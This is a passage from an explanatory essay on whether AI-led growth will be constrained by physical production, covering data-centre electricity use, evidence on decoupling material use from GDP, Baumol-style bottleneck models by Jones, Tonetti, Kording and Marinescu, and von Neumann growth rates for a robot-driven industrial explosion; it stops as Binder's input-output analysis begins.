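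A better test would compare regions. If data centres are drawing workers away from housing, construction wages should have risen most, and housebuilding fallen most, in the places with the most data centres. National totals can't separate that effect from the effects of expensive mortgages or tighter immigration policy. Data centres probably compete directly with housebuilders for electricians, since they need so much electrical work, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that AI caused the fall in housebuilding.

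If data centres replace houses, the economy may use less material without investing less. Moving $4.5 million from housebuilding to a data centre leaves total investment the same, but $3 million of that money buys a single cabinet of electronics, probably imported. For the same reason, nobody can work out the boom's use of steel, copper or cement from the amount spent.

### How much electricity?

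Electricity use is easier to measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. It expected their use to more than double by 2030, to just under 3 percent of the world total. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put it at 4.4 percent in 2023 and projected between 6.7 and 12 percent for 2028. These figures cover all data centres, not only those used for AI, and they predate most of the recent construction.

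By a rough measure, a dollar of AI computing takes somewhat more electricity than an average dollar of US GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack uses $105,000 of electricity a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what large industrial customers pay, that is about 1.3 million kilowatt-hours. At the lowest rent, $6.6 million, that comes to 0.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar of computing sold. The US economy uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours to produce some $28 trillion of GDP, or 0.14 kilowatt-hours per dollar. If rents halved and the racks used as much power as before, a dollar of AI computing would take almost three times as much electricity as an average dollar of GDP.

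## Has past growth needed less and less material?

In the 1990s, several economists argued that rich economies were becoming "weightless". Danny Quah of the London School of Economics used the term for growth that comes from software, designs and other information, which have no mass and cost almost nothing to copy. Diane Coyle popularised the idea in her book *The Weightless World* (1997). Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in speeches that the weight of American output had grown far less than its value, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and glass fibre replaced copper wire. If they were right, growth should need less and less material, and growth from AI should need very little.

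This could mean either of two things. Relative decoupling means that material use grows more slowly than GDP. Absolute decoupling means that material use falls while GDP grows. One number separates them:

elasticity = percentage growth in material use ÷ percentage growth in GDP

If GDP grows by 3 percent and material use by 1.5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5. A value between 0 and 1 is called relative decoupling, and a value below 0 is called absolute decoupling. At 0.5, each extra dollar of GDP takes less material than the average dollar did before, but the economy still uses more material every year.

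### Two ways to count tonnes

Statisticians add up the weight of four kinds of material: biomass (such as crops, wood and the grass that livestock eat), fossil fuels, metal ores, and non-metallic minerals such as sand and gravel. The International Resource Panel, a group of scientists hosted by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), keeps the main database. The panel's *Understanding Natural Resource Use with the IRP Global Material Flows Database* gives two formulas for a country's total:

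- Domestic material consumption = extraction + weight of imports − weight of exports
- Material footprint = extraction + raw materials used to make imports − raw materials used to make exports

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions for a country that imports manufactured goods. Suppose making a 1.5-tonne car takes 20 tonnes of ore, coal and other raw materials. A country that used to make the car from its own raw materials closes the factory and imports an identical one.

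| Tonnes per car | Country makes the car | Country imports the car | Foreign country that exports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic material consumption | 20 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| Material footprint | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Domestic material consumption falls by more than 90 percent, but the material footprint doesn't change, because people drive the same car and miners somewhere dig up the same ore.

Actual figures show a milder version of this. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reports that high-income countries had a domestic material consumption of 24.1 billion tonnes in 2022 but a material footprint of 29.8 billion. For upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China, domestic consumption exceeded the footprint, at 67.6 billion tonnes against 64.4 billion.

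The footprint is the better measure of what a country's growth requires, but it is less certain. Researchers can't directly weigh the ore used to make an imported car, so they estimate the footprint from tables of purchases between industries in different countries, assigning materials in proportion to spending. Different models agree on the direction of change but differ considerably in the details.

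### The world total

The world as a whole has no imports, so both measures equal total extraction. The panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (UNEP, 2024) puts extraction at 30.9 billion tonnes in 1970 and projects 106.6 billion for 2024. Over the same period, world GDP at 2014 prices rose from about $18 trillion to $93 trillion. GDP per tonne therefore rose from about $580 to $870, or 50 percent in 54 years. Output per worker and output per unit of energy both rose much faster.

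The world has therefore had relative decoupling, but not absolute decoupling. Use of all four kinds of material has at least roughly doubled.

| Billion tonnes extracted | 1970 | 2020 | 2020 as a multiple of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass | 12.6 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Fossil fuels | 6.1 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Metal ores | 2.7 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Non-metallic minerals | 9.6 | 45.3 | 4.7 |
| Total | 30.9 | 95.1 | 3.1 |

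More than half of the increase was sand, gravel and other non-metallic minerals, most of which go into buildings and roads. The total is therefore a better guide to construction than to the number of manufactured goods. It is measured by weight, so a tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of copper ore, and a factory that makes twice as many phones at half the weight may use no more material. About 40 percent of the material the world used in 2019 was fuel, food or animal feed.

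There is no sign of a turning point in newer figures. The UN Statistics Division reports that material use rose by 25 percent between 2015 and 2022, from 92.1 billion to 115.1 billion tonnes, or about 39 kilograms per person per day. The 2022 total is more than UNEP projected for 2024, although revisions to the database may explain part of the gap. World GDP grew by roughly 20 percent over the same period, so even relative decoupling seems to have stopped.

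Material extraction grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1970 and 2000 and by 3.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2012, as the internet was spreading. This seems to count against the idea of a weightless economy, but UNEP thinks a likely cause is that growth shifted to countries that were building cities and industries, especially in Asia. Middle-income countries produce about a fifth as much GDP per tonne of material as high-income countries, whose share of world GDP fell from 81 percent in 1970 to 61 percent in 2020.

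A shift like that can hide progress everywhere. Suppose rich countries use half a tonne of material per $1,000 of GDP and poorer countries use 2.5 tonnes. If rich countries produce 80 percent of world GDP, the world average is 0.9 tonnes:

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 2.5) = 0.9

Now suppose every country cuts its use per dollar by 10 percent, but the rich countries' share of GDP falls to 60 percent:

(0.6 × 0.45) + (0.4 × 2.25) = 1.17

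The world uses 30 percent more material per dollar, even though every country has become more efficient. The rise in world extraction therefore doesn't prove that growth in rich countries still needs more material, and showing that would take evidence from those countries.

### Where material use has fallen

UNEP reports that the total material footprint of high-income countries has been flat since the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, although their economies have grown. In North America, the footprint per person fell by 17 percent between 2000 and 2020, but the population grew by almost a fifth, so the total footprint barely changed while GDP rose substantially. France's footprint has stayed between about 900 million and 1,200 million tonnes since 1970, while its real GDP has more than doubled. Over the same period, Brazil's footprint rose from about 500 million to 3,500 million tonnes.

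Use of some individual materials has fallen too. In *More from Less* (2019), Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that American use of steel, copper and aluminium was below its peak. His figures mostly left out the metal in imported finished goods, so they have the same weakness as domestic material consumption.

*Decoupling material consumption from economic development* (2025) uses data on 176 countries from 1970 to 2015 and finds that as countries get richer, their material use per person first rises and then levels off or falls. The decline is clearest in high-income countries. One explanation it offers is that economies move from heavy industry into services. Cleaner technology and environmental policy may also contribute.

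The evidence for the inverted U is weaker than it first appears. When the paper fits straight lines, material use rises with income in every group of countries, though only modestly in the richest. The decline appears when it fits curves, and is clearest with the most flexible one. Flexible curves can bend sharply near the end of the data, and these data end in 2015, when many rich countries were still recovering from a slump in construction. The paper also measures domestic material consumption, so some of the decline may reflect production moving abroad.

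In *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies of how GDP relates to materials, energy and greenhouse gas emissions, selected from more than 11,000 references. They found that material use often grew more slowly than GDP (relative decoupling) but rarely fell while GDP grew (absolute decoupling). Most falls in material use came during recessions or periods of very slow growth.

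Some countries were exceptions. Domestic material consumption fell over the long term in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands while GDP grew. Japan's peaked in 1973 and then declined, but by 2005 almost half of the material it consumed was imported, so its material footprint was probably much higher. In the Czech Republic, domestic material consumption fell by 35 percent between 1990 and 2006 while GDP rose by 31 percent, after the collapse of communism forced the country to restructure its industry.

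The choice of measure made a large difference. In one study from the review, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues looked at 186 countries between 1990 and 2008 and found that 1 percent more GDP went with 0.15 percent more domestic material consumption but 0.6 percent more material footprint. Much of the apparent progress in earlier research came from counting only the weight of imported goods, not all the material used to make them. Haberl and colleagues concluded that decoupling in some countries seemed to depend on rising extraction in others, and on the buildings and infrastructure the decoupling countries had already accumulated.

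### Twenty-five apparent successes

The most thorough recent test uses the footprint, so it avoids that problem. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington (2026), in *Evaluating Decoupling Evidence*, studied 105 countries from 1970 to 2022. For each country they fitted this curve, where "ln" is the natural logarithm:

ln(footprint per person) = a + b × ln(GDP per person) + c × (ln(GDP per person) − its average)²

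If c is negative, the curve bends downwards. If its peak also lies within the range of incomes the country has had, the footprint appears to have started falling as income rose. Twenty-five countries met both conditions, more than earlier research would suggest, partly because the International Resource Panel had revised its older figures. Britain's footprint for 1970, for example, is now 2.9 tonnes per person lower, which makes the later rise and fall look more like an inverted U.

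Requena-i-Mora and Brockington then applied a stricter test, using two statistical methods that don't assume the curve has a particular shape. The fall after the peak had to be statistically clear, last for some time and rest on enough years of data.

| Result of the stricter test | Countries |
|---|---|
| Passed with both methods | Bahrain, Benin, Britain, Cuba, Malta, Papua New Guinea, Portugal, South Africa |
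| Passed with one method | Austria, Burkina Faso, Germany, Haiti, Japan, Spain, Zambia |
| Failed with both | Belgium, Belize, Burundi, Cameroon, Ghana, Liberia, Niger, Peru, Somalia, Uruguay |

The theory of a weightless economy would not predict this. The United States, the home of the software industry, isn't among the 25, while Benin, Haiti and Zambia are. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington suggest several explanations that have little to do with information technology. In Britain, Germany, Spain and some other European countries, the footprint fell after the financial and housing crash of 2008. In Zambia and other commodity exporters, high export prices can raise national income without more construction at home. Cuba has had trouble importing fuel and other goods.

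They also argue that researchers can inflate the evidence for decoupling by choosing which countries and years to study, and whether to consider how much material a country still uses.

Across all 105 countries, not only the successes, 1 percent more GDP per person goes with about 0.51 percent more material footprint per person, and that figure rises slightly with income. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington describe this as material use "accelerating" at higher incomes, but the increase is tiny. By their estimates, the figure would be about 0.56 percent in a country ten times as rich as the average. The result counts against absolute decoupling, but because both figures are well below 1 percent, it is consistent with a good deal of relative decoupling.

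Their argument about the choice of years relies on Britain, where they extended the footprint data back to 1875. With data from 1990 to 2021, the footprint peaks at an income of about $31,000 per person, which Britain has passed. With data from 1875 to 2024, the peak moves to $126 million per person, so in practice the footprint keeps rising with income. They conclude that the recent fall is a temporary fluctuation.

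I don't think that follows.

A curve fitted to 149 years will mostly reflect the long rise of an industrial country and could easily miss a change of direction in the last 20 years. The data included only about eight years after the possible turning point, too few for the stricter test. The footprint before 1970 is also an estimate, based partly on household consumption and investment, which are large parts of GDP. The long series shows that Britain's decline is recent, but it doesn't show that the decline will reverse.

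The third argument is about how much material a country still uses. Britain's material footprint is well above 6.3 tonnes per person, which would be each person's equal share if the world limited itself to 50 billion tonnes a year. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington treat that limit as one scenario among several because researchers don't agree on a safe level. The amount used matters for the environment, but a country can be far above any such limit and still grow while using less material each year.

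### Why services need materials

Services have grown as a share of rich economies for decades. One reason material use hasn't fallen further is that an economy can make more goods even as their share of GDP falls. Suppose an economy produces $50 of goods and $50 of services, and then grows to $70 of goods and $130 of services at the same prices. Goods have fallen from 50 to 35 percent of GDP, but the economy makes 40 percent more of them.

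Services such as airlines and trucking also need buildings, equipment and energy. UNEP traces materials to the needs they finally serve, and finds that buildings and transport accounted for 55 percent of world material demand in 2020. Communication accounted for about 2 percent, and only 3 percent in high-income countries. Replacing letters with emails, or discs with streaming, therefore saves little material, even if it greatly changes daily life.

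People who work in services still buy goods. A taxi driver who becomes a swimming teacher may use almost no materials at work, but if he earns more, he might buy a bigger house or a second car. Material use will stop growing only if households spend nearly all of their extra income on services, or if the goods they buy take less material to make.

Rich countries may also use less material because they have already built most of their roads, houses and power lines. In 2019, about 31 billion tonnes of material, almost a third of what the world used, went into expanding the stock of buildings, infrastructure and other lasting goods. A country that only has to maintain its stock needs much less. If that is the main reason footprints have levelled off, they could rise again when a country starts a large building programme, such as new housing or power stations for data centres.

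### If AI doubled GDP

If AI-led growth resembled past growth, doubling GDP per person would greatly increase the world's material use but not double it. With the elasticity of 0.51 from the 105 countries, the material footprint would rise by roughly 42 percent, because 2 to the power of 0.51 is 1.42. World totals since 1970 imply a higher elasticity, about 0.75, and an increase of nearly 70 percent.

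But AI-led growth might not resemble earlier growth. These elasticities reflect what people chose to buy when builders and factory workers were expensive. If AI mainly makes desk work cheaper, the extra output may need little beyond chips and electricity. If it also makes construction and manufacturing cheaper, people may want larger houses and more possessions, and material use could grow faster than these elasticities imply. None of the studies separates the effect of information technology from other changes after 1970, so they don't show which is more likely.

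The speed of growth may also affect how much material it needs. World GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1970, and some forecasts of growth with AI are far higher. The closest precedents are countries that industrialised quickly, and Haberl and colleagues found that their material use often grew as fast as GDP or faster. In China, direct material use per unit of GDP rose by 24 percent between 1990 and 2002. But China was building cities, factories and railways, so its experience is a good guide to AI-led growth only if AI leads to construction on a similar scale.

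## If thinking becomes cheap, does physical production hold growth back?

Much of what an economy produces takes both thought and physical work, and so far AI has mainly made the thought cheaper. In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol studied what happens when productivity rises quickly in some activities and hardly at all in others. The effect he described is usually called Baumol's cost disease.

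His best-known example is music. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces many times more than before. Suppose factory workers and musicians each earn $100 a day, and a factory worker makes ten clocks a day. A day's work by the quartet costs $400, as much as the labour in 40 clocks. If factory workers start making 100 clocks a day and musicians' pay keeps up with theirs, the quartet costs as much as the labour in 400 clocks. The musicians' work has become ten times as expensive relative to clocks, even though they play as well as before.

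How people then divide their spending depends on how many more clocks they buy. The division stays the same if they buy ten times as many relative to concerts, but if they buy only twice as many, clocks take a shrinking share. Rapid growth in clock production then has less and less weight in GDP growth, and the whole economy's growth rate drifts towards that of the activities that improve slowly.

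The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Summarising the paper in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he writes that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

### Computers and 3 percent of income

Computing is the usual precedent. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

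Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, track the share of US business income that goes to computers, meaning the return businesses earn on them. The share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They take the fall as a sign that computers are a poor substitute for everything else a business needs.

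The figures fit that explanation only if businesses also kept finding new uses for computers. If the uses had stayed fixed, and substitution were as hard as Jones and Tonetti assume, a hundredfold fall in price would have cut the share from 4.3 percent to about 0.2 percent. Official figures show the price of portable computers falling 36 percent a year between 1997 and 2011, a rate that produces a hundredfold fall in about ten years. For AI, growth in new uses still outweighs the fall in prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on AI computing more than doubled in 2025, even though the price of AI output of a given quality fell by 94 percent.

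### Complements and substitutes

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, firms raise their ratio of thinking to physical work by about σ percent. Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

A standard production formula turns this into a forecast. If thinking and physical work each take half of spending at the start, then:

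output = (½ × thinking^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × physical work^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This is easier to follow with σ = 0.5, which simplifies it to:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ thinking + 0.5 ÷ physical work)

The table holds physical work at 100 and lets thinking grow.

| Amount of thinking | Output if σ = 0.5 | Thinking's share of spending | Output if σ = 2 | Thinking's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
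| 200 | 133 | 33% | 146 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 9% | 433 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1% | 3,025 | 91% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0% | Unlimited | 100% |

With σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 200, however much thinking the economy has. Almost all spending shifts to physical work, even though the amount of physical work stays the same. With σ = 2, output can grow without limit because thinking can substitute for physical work.

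Jones and Tonetti give a general version for σ below 1. If tasks that take a share s of spending become unlimited, and the amount of everything else stays the same, then:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, an increase of about 2 percent. If the unlimited tasks made up half of spending, output would double. When σ is 0.8, the exponent is −4, and making that same half unlimited would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.5⁴, or 16.

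| Share of spending that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 33% | 1.11 times | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |

Once σ reaches 1, making even one task unlimited removes the ceiling on output. Small differences in σ therefore matter a great deal, especially when AI takes over a large part of the economy.

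Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19 percent. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2.

However, the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what office workers replaced by AI could produce in other jobs. If they moved to the remaining tasks with their equipment, and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent would become −1/(1−σ) and GDP would rise by 138 percent instead of 19. The true gain would be smaller, because accountants need time to retrain as electricians, and new electricians need vans and tools. But 19 percent is a low estimate of what the economy could gain once people have changed jobs.

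### Machines have improved faster than people

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to past growth. In their model, output combines many tasks, and σ is well below 1, so a task that improves slowly is a "weak link" that limits total output. For each task, firms use people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker hardly does.

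That leads to a formula for growth in total factor productivity:

productivity growth = baseline growth + machines' share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any other gains, such as better products. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, it was at most −0.1 percent a year. Machines received 35 percent of income and improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which gives:

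−0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6) ≈ 1.2 percent a year

The official statistics already count better-educated workers as a larger input, so the low figure for people doesn't mean that education was useless. Jones and Tonetti guess that today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

They also work out how much growth the economy would have lost if machines had kept improving but never taken over new tasks.

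| | Productivity growth per year | Machines' lead over people, in points per year (at least) | Growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
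| Software and publishing, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The losses in the last column come from Baumol's effect. If machines had improved but kept doing the same tasks, they would have become so cheap that their share of business income fell to nearly zero. Instead, it rose to 42 percent. Machines also improved faster than people on farms and in car plants, so physical production isn't always the slow part of the economy.

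The weakest part of the estimate is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". No official statistics show what share of tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. The tool estimated that the share of tasks done by machines in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

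### From 2 percent growth to 13 percent

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy uses part of its output to develop new ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and allows more research. In the March 2026 version of the paper, they set σ at 0.3, the average in a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour. Bayesian Investor, a blog that criticises the model, reports that a later version uses 0.2.

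The simulations differ mainly in how fast machines improve. In one, AI continues the historical pattern for private business. In the March version, growth in this simulation rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with steady growth.

In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March version, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones presented higher figures in a talk that May, under the heading "Moore's Law Everywhere". There, growth starts at 4.7 percent, rises to 7.3 percent and reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor dates the 13 percent figure to 2040. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than six years.

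Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. If they do, growth explodes, and in the fast simulation income becomes infinite by about 2060. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow simulation, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

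The model's prediction of infinite income is a sign that it leaves something out. Its only inputs are people and machines, and the economy can always make more machines. It doesn't include land, ore or energy, which could run short. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources.

In the model, human labour holds growth back, whether or not the work is physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs that might need people for decades include rewiring an old building, but also running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. If robots learned to build houses before AI learned to negotiate, office work would be the remaining weak link.

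### An intelligence sector and a physical sector

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, developed a model in which the physical side is the slow one. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy in two:

- The intelligence sector covers work that someone could do remotely. It combines people with AI.
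- The physical sector covers work that requires a body or someone's presence. It combines people with machines and buildings.

The outputs of the intelligence and physical sectors then combine into final goods and services, with their own elasticity of substitution. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, although both take a lot of thought. The intelligence sector could still be large, since 60 percent of workers could do their jobs from home at the height of the pandemic.

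Kording and Marinescu assume that AI can eventually replace everyone in the intelligence sector, but that machines are a poorer substitute for people in the physical sector. They justify the difference by how fast each input has become cheaper or more plentiful. The price of AI for a given task halves about every six months, while US businesses' capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. The average price of an industrial robot fell roughly 5 percent a year, from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline has been slowing.

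The gain from more AI equals the extra intelligence it produces times the amount each unit of that intelligence adds to final output. When the sectors are complements, the second factor shrinks towards zero, as in the σ = 0.5 column of the earlier table. A smarter controller can help a car factory produce more and waste less, but once the assembly line runs at its mechanical limit, more intelligence adds nothing. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* makes the same point with baseball, where even an infinitely intelligent player would miss some balls because his arm can move only so fast. The first factor may shrink too, because doubling the computing behind a model usually makes it less than twice as good.

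Physical production can still grow, because workers replaced by AI move into it. If half of all workers have desk jobs and all of them switch, the physical workforce doubles. This doubling can happen only once, and each worker has less equipment unless investment keeps up. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages therefore rise at first and fall later. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the transition and then level off.

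### Virtual products in place of physical ones

The ceiling disappears if virtual output can replace physical output easily enough that σ exceeds 1. A company might hold its conference online instead of flying everyone to a hotel, or a family might buy a virtual-reality holiday instead of a real one. Each improvement in AI then shifts more spending to the intelligence sector, and output can keep growing even if physical production does not grow. Kording and Marinescu find that easier substitution raises output but makes wages fall further in the later stages of automation, because customers no longer need what workers in the physical sector produce.

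Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Kording and Marinescu treat the sectors as complements, but the number they use for this comes from research on capital and labour in manufacturing, not from data on how people choose between virtual and physical products. Their most relevant evidence is that pupils did worse in school districts that taught remotely during the pandemic. This suggests video lessons were a poor substitute for a classroom in 2020, but the same may not be true of an AI tutor in 2026, which is a different product.

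Other evidence in their paper doesn't test the idea directly. For example, in a 2024 US survey, generative AI saved working-age adults an average of only 1.4 percent of their time. Physical limits could explain the small saving, but it could also be that early chatbots were weak or that many people didn't use them.

The answer probably also varies by product. A video call can replace many business trips, but virtual food can't replace dinner. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may turn more physical tasks into virtual ones, so σ could rise over time.

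If the physical and virtual sectors are complements, physical production holds growth back. Households spend a growing share of their money on physical things and in-person services, but mainly because these have become expensive relative to everything virtual. If the sectors are substitutes, physical production doesn't hold growth back, but nearly all the growth is virtual. In either case, cheap thinking alone doesn't produce a lasting surge in physical goods. That would require machines to take over physical work or thinking to make that work much more productive.

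### Will people remain the bottleneck?

Critics mostly accept that slow tasks limit overall growth, but doubt that those tasks will stay slow. The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation. It predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, arguing that the software now mainly needs more computing and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. It interprets Jones's slower simulation as putting this in the 2040s or later.

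Contrary to another of Bayesian Investor's arguments, σ will still matter once the weak links are things like energy instead of human labour, because it determines how tightly any scarce input limits output. But the scarce input could grow faster. Robots could expand the supply of power stations much faster than people improve at their jobs, which is 0.5 percent a year in Jones and Tonetti's model.

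In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to how the model treats innovation. In the model, ideas improve machines in the same general way across all tasks, but companies have strong reasons to work on bottlenecks. Baumol's effect strengthens those reasons, because the more a slow task costs, the more a company can earn by automating it. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow with investment. More of these workers would relieve shortages of programmers and analysts, but not of plumbers.

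Other models show that bottlenecks need not be permanent. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they gather data from their work. When tasks are complements, automation spreads until machines do every task, because they improve at the next task to be automated about as quickly as at the tasks they already do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

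*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes instead that some essential physical tasks are very hard or impossible to automate. The title refers to roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for machines. In this model, people remain necessary if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing. If computing is limited, they also remain necessary when automating such a task would take a very large but finite amount. This conclusion depends on the assumption that such tasks exist, and a forecast of explosive growth depends on the opposite assumption.

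Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how much depends on the speed of automation. They estimate the strength of the feedback between automation and research with this approximation, in which rates are in percent:

feedback = (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3

In their central case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, the result is almost exactly 1. At 4 percent, roughly the rate in the computer industry, it is about 2. A critic can therefore keep the model and still forecast explosive growth by expecting machines to take over the remaining tasks faster than before.

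Jones doesn't rule this out. He concludes in his talk that growth could explode, "but slowly". He notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He also recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they are better paid, because reading scans is only part of their job. According to the blog Future Economist, Jones told an audience in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's progress but might overlook obstacles to using it widely. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes Jones's admission that his own view "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions".

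The history of self-driving cars supports Jones's point that it can take a long time to get from a working prototype to widespread use. It is weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because for much of that history the software wasn't good enough, and AI is now improving software faster than anything else. A reader of Kording's article raises the same objection about robots in general: if a lack of intelligence holds them back more than their hardware does, better AI should speed up physical work too. The slow fall in robot prices doesn't rule this out, because a $20,000 robot arm with better software can do jobs it couldn't do before. But better software won't shorten the time it takes to manufacture millions of robots, or to prove to a regulator that they are safe around people.

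## Could robots make physical production itself grow much faster?

A carmaker that wants to double its output needs twice as much steel, twice as much machinery and, unless it finds a better method, twice as many workers. Other companies can make more steel and machinery, but not more workers. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, that limit would disappear. Growth would then depend on how quickly robots could use existing factories, mines and power stations to build more of them, and most of the growth would be physical. Some researchers call this an "industrial explosion".

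### An economy of steel and machines

The main tool for estimating this speed is the input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. It lists what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity and ore bought by an aluminium smelter and the aluminium bought by an aircraft factory. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

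Imagine an economy with two industries and no human workers. Steelworks make steel, and machine shops turn the steel into machines, which do the work in both industries. Each machine in a steelworks makes 40 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine shop uses 10 tonnes of steel a year to make one new machine. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| | Steelworks | Machine shops |
|---|---|---|
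| Machines at the start of the year | 20 | 80 |
| Output during the year | 800 tonnes of steel | 80 machines |
| Steel used | 0 | 800 tonnes |
| Machines that wear out | 2 | 8 |

The economy starts with 100 machines, makes 80 and loses 10, so it ends the year with 170. If it puts 34 of them in steelworks and 136 in machine shops, it will grow by 70 percent again the next year. No other split can sustain faster growth. With only 10 of the first 100 machines in steelworks, the economy would make enough steel for just 40 new machines. With 30 in steelworks, the machine shops would make only 70 machines and leave 500 tonnes of steel unused.

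The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum for any number of industries. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything it makes. At that rate, the following equation holds for every product at once:

output = amount used up as inputs + replacements for worn-out equipment + (growth rate × equipment in use)

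For machines, 80 = 0 + 10 + (0.7 × 100). For steel, 800 = 800 + 0 + 0. With hundreds of industries, the equations form an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve for both the growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it.

If households take 35 of the 70 extra machines for themselves, growth falls to 35 percent. If each machine needs a human operator, and the number of operators grows by 1 percent a year, most of the new machines stand idle. Binder argues that real economies face similar limits. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

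### 398 industries and a $30,000 robot

Binder applies von Neumann's method to the US economy in a series of articles called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Part 1 uses the 2017 input-output tables, which cover 398 industries, and data on each industry's buildings and equipment, including how fast they wear out. Binder assumes machines do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same.

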